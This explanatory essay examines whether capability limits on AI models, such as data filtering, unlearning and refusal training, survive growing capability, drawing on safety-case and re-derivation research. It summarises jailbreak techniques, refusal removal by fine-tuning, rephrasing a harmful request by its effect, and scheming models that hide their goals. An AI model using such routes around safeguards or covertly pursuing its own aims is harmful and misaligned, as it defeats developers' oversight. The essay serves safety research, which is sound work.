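# Whether capability limits can last as AI systems grow more capable

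## What is a capability limit, and what does it promise?

A capability limit is anything that makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system unable to do something, rather than unwilling or forbidden to do it. Developers create some limits on purpose, for instance by leaving research on dangerous viruses out of the text a system learns from. Other limits, such as a system being bad at breaking into power stations, exist only because the technology has not advanced further, and the developer's role is to test the system and show that the limit is there. Limits matter for safety because the harms that worry researchers most, such as a novice getting expert help with a biological weapon or an AI system working against its own developers, require skill. A system cannot cause such harm as long as it lacks the skill.

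Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to help anyone keep bees. It could impose a capability limit by training a model without any material on beekeeping, so that the model gives confused or invented answers to questions about swarming. It could instead use refusal training, which means building a model that can answer these questions well and then teaching it to decline them. Or it could leave the model unchanged, ban questions about beekeeping in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who ask anyway.

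A beekeeper can break the company's rule and hope that nobody notices. The beekeeper can also try to get around refusal training by looking for a wording that the model will answer, which is called a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, lists several methods, including putting the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks of this sort on leading models. If a model has no knowledge of beekeeping, no wording can get that knowledge out of it.

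### How a model comes to know things

Today's systems are neural networks, large webs of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. Nobody enters facts one by one, so the model's information about bees comes from all the passages about bees it has processed, which is presumably one reason why removing a subject afterwards is hard. Methods for doing this are called unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues report that the suppressed ability can come back and other abilities can get worse.

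Data filtering acts earlier, by removing selected material before pre-training starts. Knowledge that the developer keeps out in this way, or takes out later, is called withheld knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology relevant to weapons. A program first checked each document against a list of suspicious words, and more than nine in ten documents contained too few of them to need further checks. The rest went to a small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, which estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted material and rejected those above a set score. The second stage helps because listed words also appear in harmless text. A word list for beekeeping, for example, might catch histories of the British Empire because they contain "queen" and "colony". In one version the team skipped the second stage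 and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents, which must have included much harmless text. Some material can't be sorted into harmful and harmless because it is dual-use knowledge, which serves both good and bad ends. An account of the weak points in a country's defences against epidemics, for example, would help both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them.

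Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Refusal training is usually a form of fine-tuning in which people demonstrate or rate answers, and the training pushes the model towards the ones they approve of. The underlying knowledge mostly remains. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 study quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, call the typical result of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around intact abilities, and a little more fine-tuning can remove it. Even safeguards designed to survive such tampering failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. Models that had never been trained on the withheld biology resisted it for much longer.

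That difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what users type, block an answer or ban an account. Once the weights are public, it can no longer do any of this or recall the copies. Rules become nearly impossible to enforce and refusals become easy to remove, but a gap in the model's knowledge is present in every copy people download.

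A model can also use information that isn't in its weights. Most systems can read documents that a user pastes in, and many can search the web. If the chatbot that knows nothing about bees is given a beekeeping manual, it can answer from the manual. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could likewise use the missing biology once someone supplied it. So a limit on what a model has learned gives full protection only if someone also controls what the model can look up, or if the material is hard to find.

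### The inability argument

In several British industries, operators of dangerous equipment write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, using the analogy of a robber, who stands for the AI system, and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or is unwilling to steal (trustworthiness). The fourth kind, deference, is like accepting the word of the head of the security firm that the diamond is safe. For AI, this means relying on the word of other AI systems that have proved credible.

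The chatbot that never learned about bees is the infant. Refusal training supports a claim of trustworthiness, and terms of service backed by monitoring are a form of control. An inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, has to meet a stiff standard in this scheme. It must hold even if the system sat on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, or if its developer published the weights. Clymer and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show:

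1. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, has worked out how users or the AI itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. For a bioweapon, the stand-in might be a set of questions about developing one.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after testers have fine-tuned it to do them.
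4. Fine-tuning is a reliable way of bringing out an ability that is there.
5. The system will stay incapable for the whole period of use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as inventive as the users and the AI system it stands in for.

Testers fine-tune the model because it is much harder to show that a model can't do a task than that it can. One success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly or that a more advanced system concealed what it could do. Failure after training on worked examples is much better evidence of inability, though Clymer and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands well when this method is reliable. They therefore also want the system to fail at clearly easier versions of the task, as a margin of safety in case someone finds a clever new way of using it. Many developers have built similar tests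 into their policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer is in effect relying on the model's inability.

A capability limit is attractive because nobody needs to trust a system that cannot help with a harmful task, and nobody can talk it into helping. The same limit protects against both people who misuse a model and a model with bad aims of its own, which otherwise call for quite different defences. In 2025, Google DeepMind used an inability argument against the second danger for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, focusing on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. DeepMind argued that a schemer could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that, judging by the tests,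 Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), credit this approach with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good.

The reviewers were less persuaded by the premise that the harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily. An inability argument depends on correctly identifying what the harm requires, and the account here looks too narrow. The reviewers' other complaint bears on how long such an argument can last. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model a better product, so the developer "will be actively working to introduce" many of the abilities that would undo its own argument.

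Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capability as "strong" for the confidence they can give and "weak" for scalability, meaning how well an argument still works for very powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work in a major economy, measured by economic value, would probably also be able to do some dangerous things, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. They expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives inability arguments the leading role in early safety cases but not in the long run. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still includes an inability part, but a note says it is expected to be dropped from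 any future version.

These forecasts come from people who design safety cases, and they concern the very broad claim that a system could not cause a catastrophe by any route. A narrower limit might last longer. A model could do half the work of an economy and still have no knowledge of one family of viruses, unless general ability also supplies that knowledge.

### Bostrom on capability control

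The idea that capability limits are a stopgap predates today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. He divided the answers into capability control, which restricts what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control covers four methods. Boxing confines the machine and its channels to the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Tripwires shut it down at signs of danger. Stunting limits its intellectual faculties or its access to information. Stunting is closest to a capability limit as defined here, since the other methods mostly restrain a machine that remains capable. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, observed that stunting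 a system by restricting its data overlaps with boxing.

Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting. A machine that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is just another piece of unintelligent software, safe but irrelevant because someone else will build an unstunted machine a little later. Bostrom also did not think that limiting a superintelligence to facts from a single narrow field would guarantee safety, since it might infer a great deal from very little information. He called it imprudent to make information deprivation the main check on such a machine.

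Bostrom does not say how many years capability control could remain useful. Some forms of stunting might help while a machine is under development, by slowing its gains and letting its makers test it below full strength. But he calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because people will have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they mean to keep it confined forever. This judgment applies to machines that outclass humans across the board, and it leaves open what a limit can do for a system well short of that. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which is helpful while people look for something better. The post also says this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help bring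 about a more stable situation.

### Three ways a limit can end

Bostrom's dilemma includes two ways a capability limit can fail, since the machine may overcome its limit or a rival may never have had one. The people in charge can also cause a limit to fail.

A system can outgrow its limit. If the limit was only a lack of skill, a later version may pass the test that the earlier one failed. If the developer withheld knowledge, the system may work it out by reasoning or research from what remains available (re-derivation). A chatbot that knows nothing about beekeeping but a lot about entomology, botany and carpentry might design a workable hive. Clymer and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a system keeps learning from its users and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infers steps towards a weapon.

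Or other systems may lack the limit. A beekeeper who gets no help from the chatbot that knows nothing about bees can go to a competitor. The limit still protects against bad aims in the model that has it, but it no longer keeps the help from anyone who wants it. A leading developer that holds back a skill delays access to it by roughly the catch-up time, which is the number of months between the first model reaching a capability and others matching it.

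Finally, the owner can remove the limit. A developer may train the missing subject back in because customers ask for it or a competitor sells it. The developer can also lift the limit partially through trusted access, which gives a restricted capability only to users it has vetted. If the model is open-weight, anyone who has downloaded a copy can fine-tune it on texts about the missing subject without the developer's permission.

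## Why would a capable system work out what it was never taught?

The first people to build a good beehive had nobody to teach them. The argument that a capable system will likewise work out what its developer withheld has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People once discovered the withheld knowledge, so it is possible to reach it without a teacher.
2. The knowledge is connected to other knowledge that the system keeps.
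3. The system reasons at least as well as the discoverers did.
4. Therefore, withholding the knowledge only delays the system.

The premise about discovery is hard to dispute, since a developer can only filter out text that somebody was able to write. But the discoverers usually had instruments, colleagues and years of time, and a system without these would have to make up for them by reasoning. The premise about reasoning would have sounded fanciful ten years ago but now holds in at least some fields. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), a study of large language models (LLMs), mentions two recent results to which AI models contributed. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The other is a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids,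 break down in finite time.

The conclusion is vaguer than it looks, because a delay could last a week or a century. Its length depends mostly on what "connected" means.

### Why it is hard to cut out a single fact

A developer might want a model to know everything except one thing. In *Epistemic exclusion*, a page first written for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) noted that nobody had investigated how to build such a system. One possible use was an AI that never models human minds in detail and so can't manipulate its programmers. But most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. The electricity bill and the deliveries to the house depend partly on what is down there, so a system that predicts them accurately probably needs something that works as a model of the basement.

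Yudkowsky also imagined a good mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). Deleting every sentence that mentions 333 would not be enough, because the mathematician could use casting out nines, which tests whether nine divides a number by checking whether it divides the sum of the digits. Here 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so nine divides 333, which is therefore not prime. The developer would have to remove this test or make the mathematician ignore it whenever 333 came up. Even then, someone could ask the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), and the answer would show that 333 has factors, so the developer would have to damage the mathematician's ability to do ordinary multiplication too.

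*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about knowledge that is less tightly connected than arithmetic. It separates axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, from theorems, which combine them. Its toy example has six axioms: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the model still has every axiom that defines a tiger, because cats and zebras need the same ones. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's understanding of zebras. The paper describes the same conflict in a model that should help with school chemistry but not with bombs.

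The argument covers data filtering as well as unlearning. No removal method can do better than a model that never saw the forbidden material, and that model still has the axioms. In the scenario described, however, a user reintroduces the missing concept in the prompt. A user who types that a tiger is a big, striped cat has already derived the concept for the model. Finding the right combination itself is harder for a model, because there are about 166 million ways to pick three facts from 1,000, and most of them are of no interest.

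A person with a harmful aim can narrow this search by describing the effect they want, even if they don't know the answer. An objection to O'Brien and colleagues' filter, on the discussion page *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, gives the example of someone who never uses the word "bomb" and instead asks for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in all directions in under a second. The model then only has to work out how to produce that effect. It also has an advantage over the original discoverers if the user knows that the thing can be done, because the discoverers often could not be sure it was possible.

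*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can in practice emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how the answer changes with the amount and quality of the data and the size of the model. It also cites experiments that suggest models have a "surprising ability" to infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This roughly fits the tiger example. A broad filter also removes many of the facts from which a model could work out the missing knowledge, but it removes harmless knowledge, such as facts about zebras, along with them.

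### Facts that follow from rules and facts that do not

A fact can be connected to many others and still be impossible to work out by reasoning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why language models make things up, and distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If that sentence is missing from the training data, a model can only guess what she ate.

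Their theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days will see rain on about 30% of them. Kalai and Vempala estimate how much a model has not seen using the Good–Turing estimate, a method from 1953 that counts the facts that appear exactly once in the data. Similarly, if many of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species seen only once, the birdwatcher will probably see a new species on the next walk. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model states falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of once-seen facts or higher. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, about half of what the model generates about lunches will be false. Further training can lower the rate, but it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

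Das and Srivastava (2026) go further within the same framework in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model that innovates at all will, with high probability, also state falsehoods. More data alone does not prevent this. Re-derivation is a kind of innovation, so the result might seem to imply that a system trying to work out what its developer withheld is likely to state falsehoods too.

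It isn't, at least not in general, because the proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the data. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' lunches but plainly wrong for 333. Das and Srivastava also state explicitly that a "fact" in this framework is just a statement that belongs to the source of the training data, with no further notion of truth. The theorem applies when the data give no clue about unseen statements, so we can infer little from it about a subject with rules.

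Most withheld subjects probably contain both facts that a system could work out and facts that someone has to observe. Bees leave a gap of roughly 6 to 9 millimetres open as a passage, but they glue up narrower gaps and build comb in wider ones, so a hive with removable frames only works if the builder gets that gap right. Nobody can deduce the figure from geometry, so someone has to measure it. Some dangerous knowledge likewise needs laboratory work. Still, a system that knows the size of a bee can narrow the range, ruling out both half a millimetre and half a metre.

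### Discoveries as informed guesses

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries are typically like the beekeeper's gap, where the evidence favours some guesses without settling which is right. They show that discovery would be practically impossible under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, since no unseen statement would stand out from the many false ones, and they change the assumptions to allow it. In their version, they treat statements that the data already settle as obvious and group them with what the model has seen. The remaining statements fall into two groups. A small frontier contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the data. The other group contains arbitrary statements that are almost certainly false.

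A model that explores the frontier will also be wrong a lot. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce about one falsehood for each discovery, and if the chance is one in ten, about nine. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention Isaac Newton, who found the law of gravitation and also put great effort into alchemy and searching the Bible for hidden prophecies.

Their upper bound on discovery is:

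expected probability of discovery ≤ β × ( μ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N) )

The left side is the probability that the model generates a true statement from the frontier, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about what is true. On the right, μ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, CE is the model's calibration error and N is the number of training documents. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that N is 10,000, δ is 0.05, μ is 0.2, CE is 0.05 and no frontier candidate is more than 50% likely to be true. The square root is then about 0.035 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.285, or about 0.14, so at most about 14% of what the model generates should be discoveries.

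In the proof, each frontier candidate has at most a probability β of being true, so at most a fraction β of what the model says about the frontier can be discoveries. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output about the frontier is at most the share of true statements it has not yet seen. Miscalibration adds at most CE to this limit. The Good–Turing count estimates the unseen share, and the square-root term allows for error in that estimate.

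The assumptions are strong. Each document contains one statement, all the training statements are true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Calibration must also treat frontier candidates separately from statements the model has seen. For withheld knowledge, the most problematic assumption is that the training documents are a random sample. A filter removes documents because of their subject, and a fact it removes completely is not counted among the facts that appear once. So nobody could use the count of once-seen facts in a filtered dataset to calculate how likely the model is to recover the missing subject. Uzunoglu and colleagues also say that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

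Even so, the bound shows how much intelligence can help. β measures how much support an ideal reasoner could find in the data for a candidate, and it does not depend on the model. A cleverer system with the same data can waste fewer guesses on the arbitrary region and choose better-supported candidates, but no more than a fraction β of its frontier guesses should turn out true. So reasoning as well as the discoverers did is not enough for a system to re-derive their findings if they had evidence it lacks. But the bound applies to single statements. A system with a 1% chance of being right each time has about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 independent tries, although it then needs some way to recognise the right answer.

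Uzunoglu and colleagues also ran experiments with two open-weight models. In one task, the models trained on data from the November 2024 version of a materials database, then had to name compounds that first appeared in the September 2025 version, given a description of each compound's structure and properties. The team varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. With 16 tries per compound, one model found 21.3% of the compounds when that share was zero and 27.8% when it was 100%. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't test the size of the ceiling, because the theorem concerns statements made without a prompt and these prompts contained many clues. Success depended more on the clues than on the share of once-seen combinations. It fell to 13.9% when the model got only the list of elements. It rose to 56.4% when the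 model also got half of a chain of reasoning written by a stronger model that had seen the answer.

The team also gave the materials task to models whose extra training had covered only DNA sequences. These models did much worse, and facts about DNA that they had seen just once no longer helped. Skill at discovery in one field did not carry over to another without some data from the second field, which is another reason for a filter to remove whole fields rather than single facts.

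### Ten missing steps

Withheld knowledge is often a procedure, and a procedure can fail at any step. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter has removed a ten-step procedure, and the system has a 0.2 chance of guessing each step correctly from what it still knows. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If better reasoning raises the chance per step to 0.8, its chance of getting all ten right rises to about one in nine. Improvements per step compound in the same way with other figures.

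Now suppose the system can check each step before going on to the next. If each guess has a 0.2 chance of being right, a step takes five guesses on average, so ten steps take about 50.

| Chance of guessing a step | Average number of complete attempts, if only the finished procedure can be checked | Average number of single guesses, if each step can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
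| 0.4 | 9,537 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 165 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 12.5 |

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses almost the same example to explain how people solve hard problems. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs only about 500. Simon thought all human problem solving mixes trial and error with clues like these, and that experience with similar problems also helps. In the ten-step case, such experience would raise the chance of guessing each step correctly.

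So better reasoning and quick checks can each shorten the time a limit lasts, without much help from the other. How long a check takes depends on the subject. A system that writes software can run the program and see within seconds whether it works. If a check takes a week and the system has a 0.2 chance of guessing each step correctly, checking every step takes about 50 guesses, or nearly a year. Testing only finished procedures would take almost 190,000 years at 0.2, but about nine weeks at 0.8. At 0.8, checking every step would be slightly slower, at about twelve weeks, because a complete attempt needs only one check.

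The table also suggests that a limit without intermediate checks could fail rather suddenly. If testers let each new model attempt the whole procedure 1,000 times, a model at 0.2 would almost certainly fail every time, a model at 0.4 would have about a 90% chance of never succeeding, and a model at 0.6 would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers who recorded only complete successes might see no successes for two generations and then find that the limit had gone. They would have had warning if they had scored the steps separately.

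The calculation treats each guess as independent, but a model that misunderstands a step may repeat the same mistake a thousand times. It also assumes that the system knows which steps are missing. If the chance of guessing correctly is 0.2 for nine steps but only 0.001 for the tenth, the average number of guesses rises from 50 to 1,045, even when the system can check every step. If the system has no chance of guessing one step, perhaps because it is an arbitrary fact with too many possible values, reasoning alone will never complete the procedure.

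### Derivable in principle, and derivable soon

A system doesn't necessarily know everything that follows from what it knows. In the standard formal model of knowledge, anyone who knows some facts also knows all their logical consequences, a flaw logicians call logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of handling this flaw and gives an example from computer security. Designers count on attackers being unable to factor a large number (find the smaller numbers that multiply together to make it). The attackers have all the information they need, but not enough computing time.

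*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses prime numbers to illustrate the difference between an answer being determined and being known. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it certainly exists, and a program could be written that is guaranteed to find it. Yet no mathematician would call that prime known, because nobody had an efficient method that would provably produce it. In the same sense, withheld knowledge can be fully determined by what a model has learned and still be unknown to the model.

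The factoring of RSA-260 shows how long an answer can go unfound even when the available information determines it. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, the product of two primes, published as a challenge to measure the strength of a common form of encryption. Anyone with a computer can check the answer at once by multiplying the two primes. The PrimePages entry for the larger prime, *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), credits Eric Lu with factoring RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. The previous record, for a number only ten digits shorter, dated from February 2020. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking an encryption key of this size is about as hard as breaking a 74-bit key of a simpler kind, which has around 19 billion trillion possible values. In the scheme of Uzunoglu and colleagues, the factors would count as obvious because the number itself determines them, and the theory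 considers what the evidence supports but not how much work it takes to find it.

Checking a proposed factorization always took little computation, but that was not enough to make the factors easy to find. A wrong guess at a factor doesn't show whether it was close. Mathematicians have much better methods than guessing, but the number still went unfactored for years.

The most important factor is how fast the work grows as the problem gets longer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* contrasts exponential growth, where each added part multiplies the work, with polynomial growth, which is much slower. Evolution can keep partial successes and build on them. Critics compare it to a tornado assembling a jumbo jet in a junkyard, but a tornado would have to assemble every part at once. It could in principle succeed, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially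 with the number of parts. The work for the ten-step procedure can grow either way, depending on what the system can check. With twenty steps, each with a 0.2 chance of being guessed correctly, a system that could check every step would need about 100 guesses, while one that could check only the finished procedure would need about 95 trillion attempts.

Defenders of capability limits can therefore accept every premise of the re-derivation argument and still reply that a limit may hold for years. Yudkowsky, who raised the problem of the basement, similarly conceded that most practical reasons for keeping something from an AI require only enough ignorance for the purpose, and perhaps not a system that cannot predict the forbidden thing at all but predicts everything else perfectly. How much ignorance is enough depends on who is searching. A novice with a chatbot subscription may give up after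 a few hundred failures. An AI system pursuing its own aims on a company's computers could make millions of attempts, so the same gap in its knowledge might protect against the novice for much longer than against the system.

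## Have AI systems rediscovered what was kept from them?

Theory doesn't predict how long a gap in a model's knowledge will last, so researchers have hidden information from models to see whether they can recover it. Models have identified a city that they knew only by its distances from other places, and rebuilt 11 of 20 famous algorithms after researchers suppressed the models' knowledge of those algorithms. A model trained on books older than computers has written one-line computer programs. Models have also found new mathematical results, which no training data contained. But nobody seems to have kept a whole subject from one of the most capable models and then given it time to work the subject out. That test matters most to anyone who relies on withholding knowledge to limit what a model can do.

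### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could piece together a fact from indirect hints in its training data. The researchers gave five large cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between these cities and known ones. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would give away the answer, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without including the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing.

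Ten fine-tuned copies of the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. Models trained the same way on pairs of inputs and outputs could write out simple functions, such as x + 14. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, which suggests that the ability grows with model size, although the two models may differ in other ways.

The effect was unreliable, however. Models did poorly when the training data mixed two unnamed functions, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that dangerous knowledge would require. The researchers' purpose-built dataset also had about 5,000 training examples per city. The hints that a filter leaves behind would probably be fewer, and scattered among documents on other subjects.

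Later work makes the result look less like discovery. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and examined what the fine-tuning had changed. Often it had, in effect, added one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. They tentatively suggest that this pushes the model towards a concept it already has. The effect was also fragile. On these two tasks, fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer of the network produced it, but fine-tuning every layer produced almost none of it.

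GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to work out which familiar city it was dealing with. A closer test of whether a model can rediscover withheld knowledge would remove Paris from the training data altogether. The model would then have to infer, from the railways and motorways converging on an empty patch of northern France, that a very large city must be there.

### Twenty suppressed algorithms

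Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came closer to this by trying to remove the target itself. They tested three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 20 algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving a problem) that every computer scientist learns. For each algorithm, they used a form of unlearning that rewarded the model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit too short for a slow method. The model could run its code, and when a submission failed, a second copy of the model tried to diagnose the error. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

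Between them, the models rediscovered eleven of the algorithms at least once and never rediscovered the other nine. The table gives the success rates of the largest model, Gemma-4-12B, on a few of the algorithms, with no hint and with a step-by-step explanation in plain English.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 98.4% | 99.2% |
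| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest route through a network | 88.3% | 100% |
| Euclid | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Prim | Finds the cheapest links that connect every point | 3.1% | 93.8% |
| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0% | 88.3% |
| Hungarian | Assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost | 0% | 17.2% |

The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as fairly easy, but none of the six it rates as harder.

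Some of these figures are probably too high, because unlearning leaves traces. When the team questioned Gemma about Dijkstra's algorithm after the unlearning, about a quarter of its answers still revealed something, so the 88% may come largely from memory. Memory is a less likely explanation for Kadane's algorithm, which one of the smaller models rebuilt in 96% of attempts even though none of its answers had revealed anything about it. Other figures may be too low, because unlearning can damage a model more generally. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned an algorithm for reversing a form of data compression, and it never recovered that algorithm without help. Still, it succeeded in almost half of its attempts with step-by-step hints, so it had kept much of its programming skill.

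Zhao and colleagues also tried blocking models from writing an algorithm's name, without removing any knowledge. Success fell by 23 percentage points on average, which they take as a sign that the models lean heavily on memory. Because the knowledge was still in the weights, this is also a clear case of models failing at something they were still able to do.

Diagnoses of failed programs raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but they didn't help it recover any more algorithms, and neither did diagnoses from a stronger model. This is probably because the tests show whether the finished program works and how fast it runs, but not whether a half-formed idea is on the right track. Hints did supply this information, and with step-by-step hints two of the three models recovered all 20 algorithms. Someone who already understands the outline of a withheld procedure could therefore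 get much more out of a model than a novice could.

All three models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for larger ones.

### Models trained on old books

A model that has unlearned something was still trained on it, so training a model from scratch on text written before the answer existed should be a cleaner test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, using English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

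Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so talkie's training data should contain nothing about programming them. Levine and colleagues gave it and smaller models of the same kind short Python programming exercises, with a few worked examples in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. For the best of these answers, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to decode it. The model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus.

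Levine and colleagues see some understanding of inverse functions in this. They may be right, but the prompt supplied the language and nearly all of the answer, so this is far from rediscovering programming. More interestingly, larger models of this kind did slowly but steadily better.

Another project, Machina Mirabilis, trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the experiments that led to relativity and quantum theory. The model, GPT-1900, has only 3.29 billion parameters, so it is hard to conclude much from its answers. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It got 23.9% of the harder ones right, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. On the same questions, talkie scored 35.6%, compared with 28.2% for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 51.6% for Qwen3-4B,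 a modern model less than a third of talkie's size.

Old text is also hard to learn from. All of it comes from scanned pages, and the scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

A model as weak as talkie would fail to invent relativity even if its training data contained enough evidence. Small differences in the quality of reasoning can greatly change the chance of success at a task with many steps, so we can learn very little from talkie's failures about what a frontier model would do with the same data.

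This problem won't go away soon. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The supply of historical text is fixed, so going much further would require either using the same text better or adding synthetic text, which could carry modern knowledge.

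### How later knowledge gets in

Failures are hard to interpret because the models are small. Successes are also hard to interpret because of leakage, where knowledge from after the cutoff gets into the training data. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and a genuine Victorian book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch anachronisms, yet an earlier version of talkie gave details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

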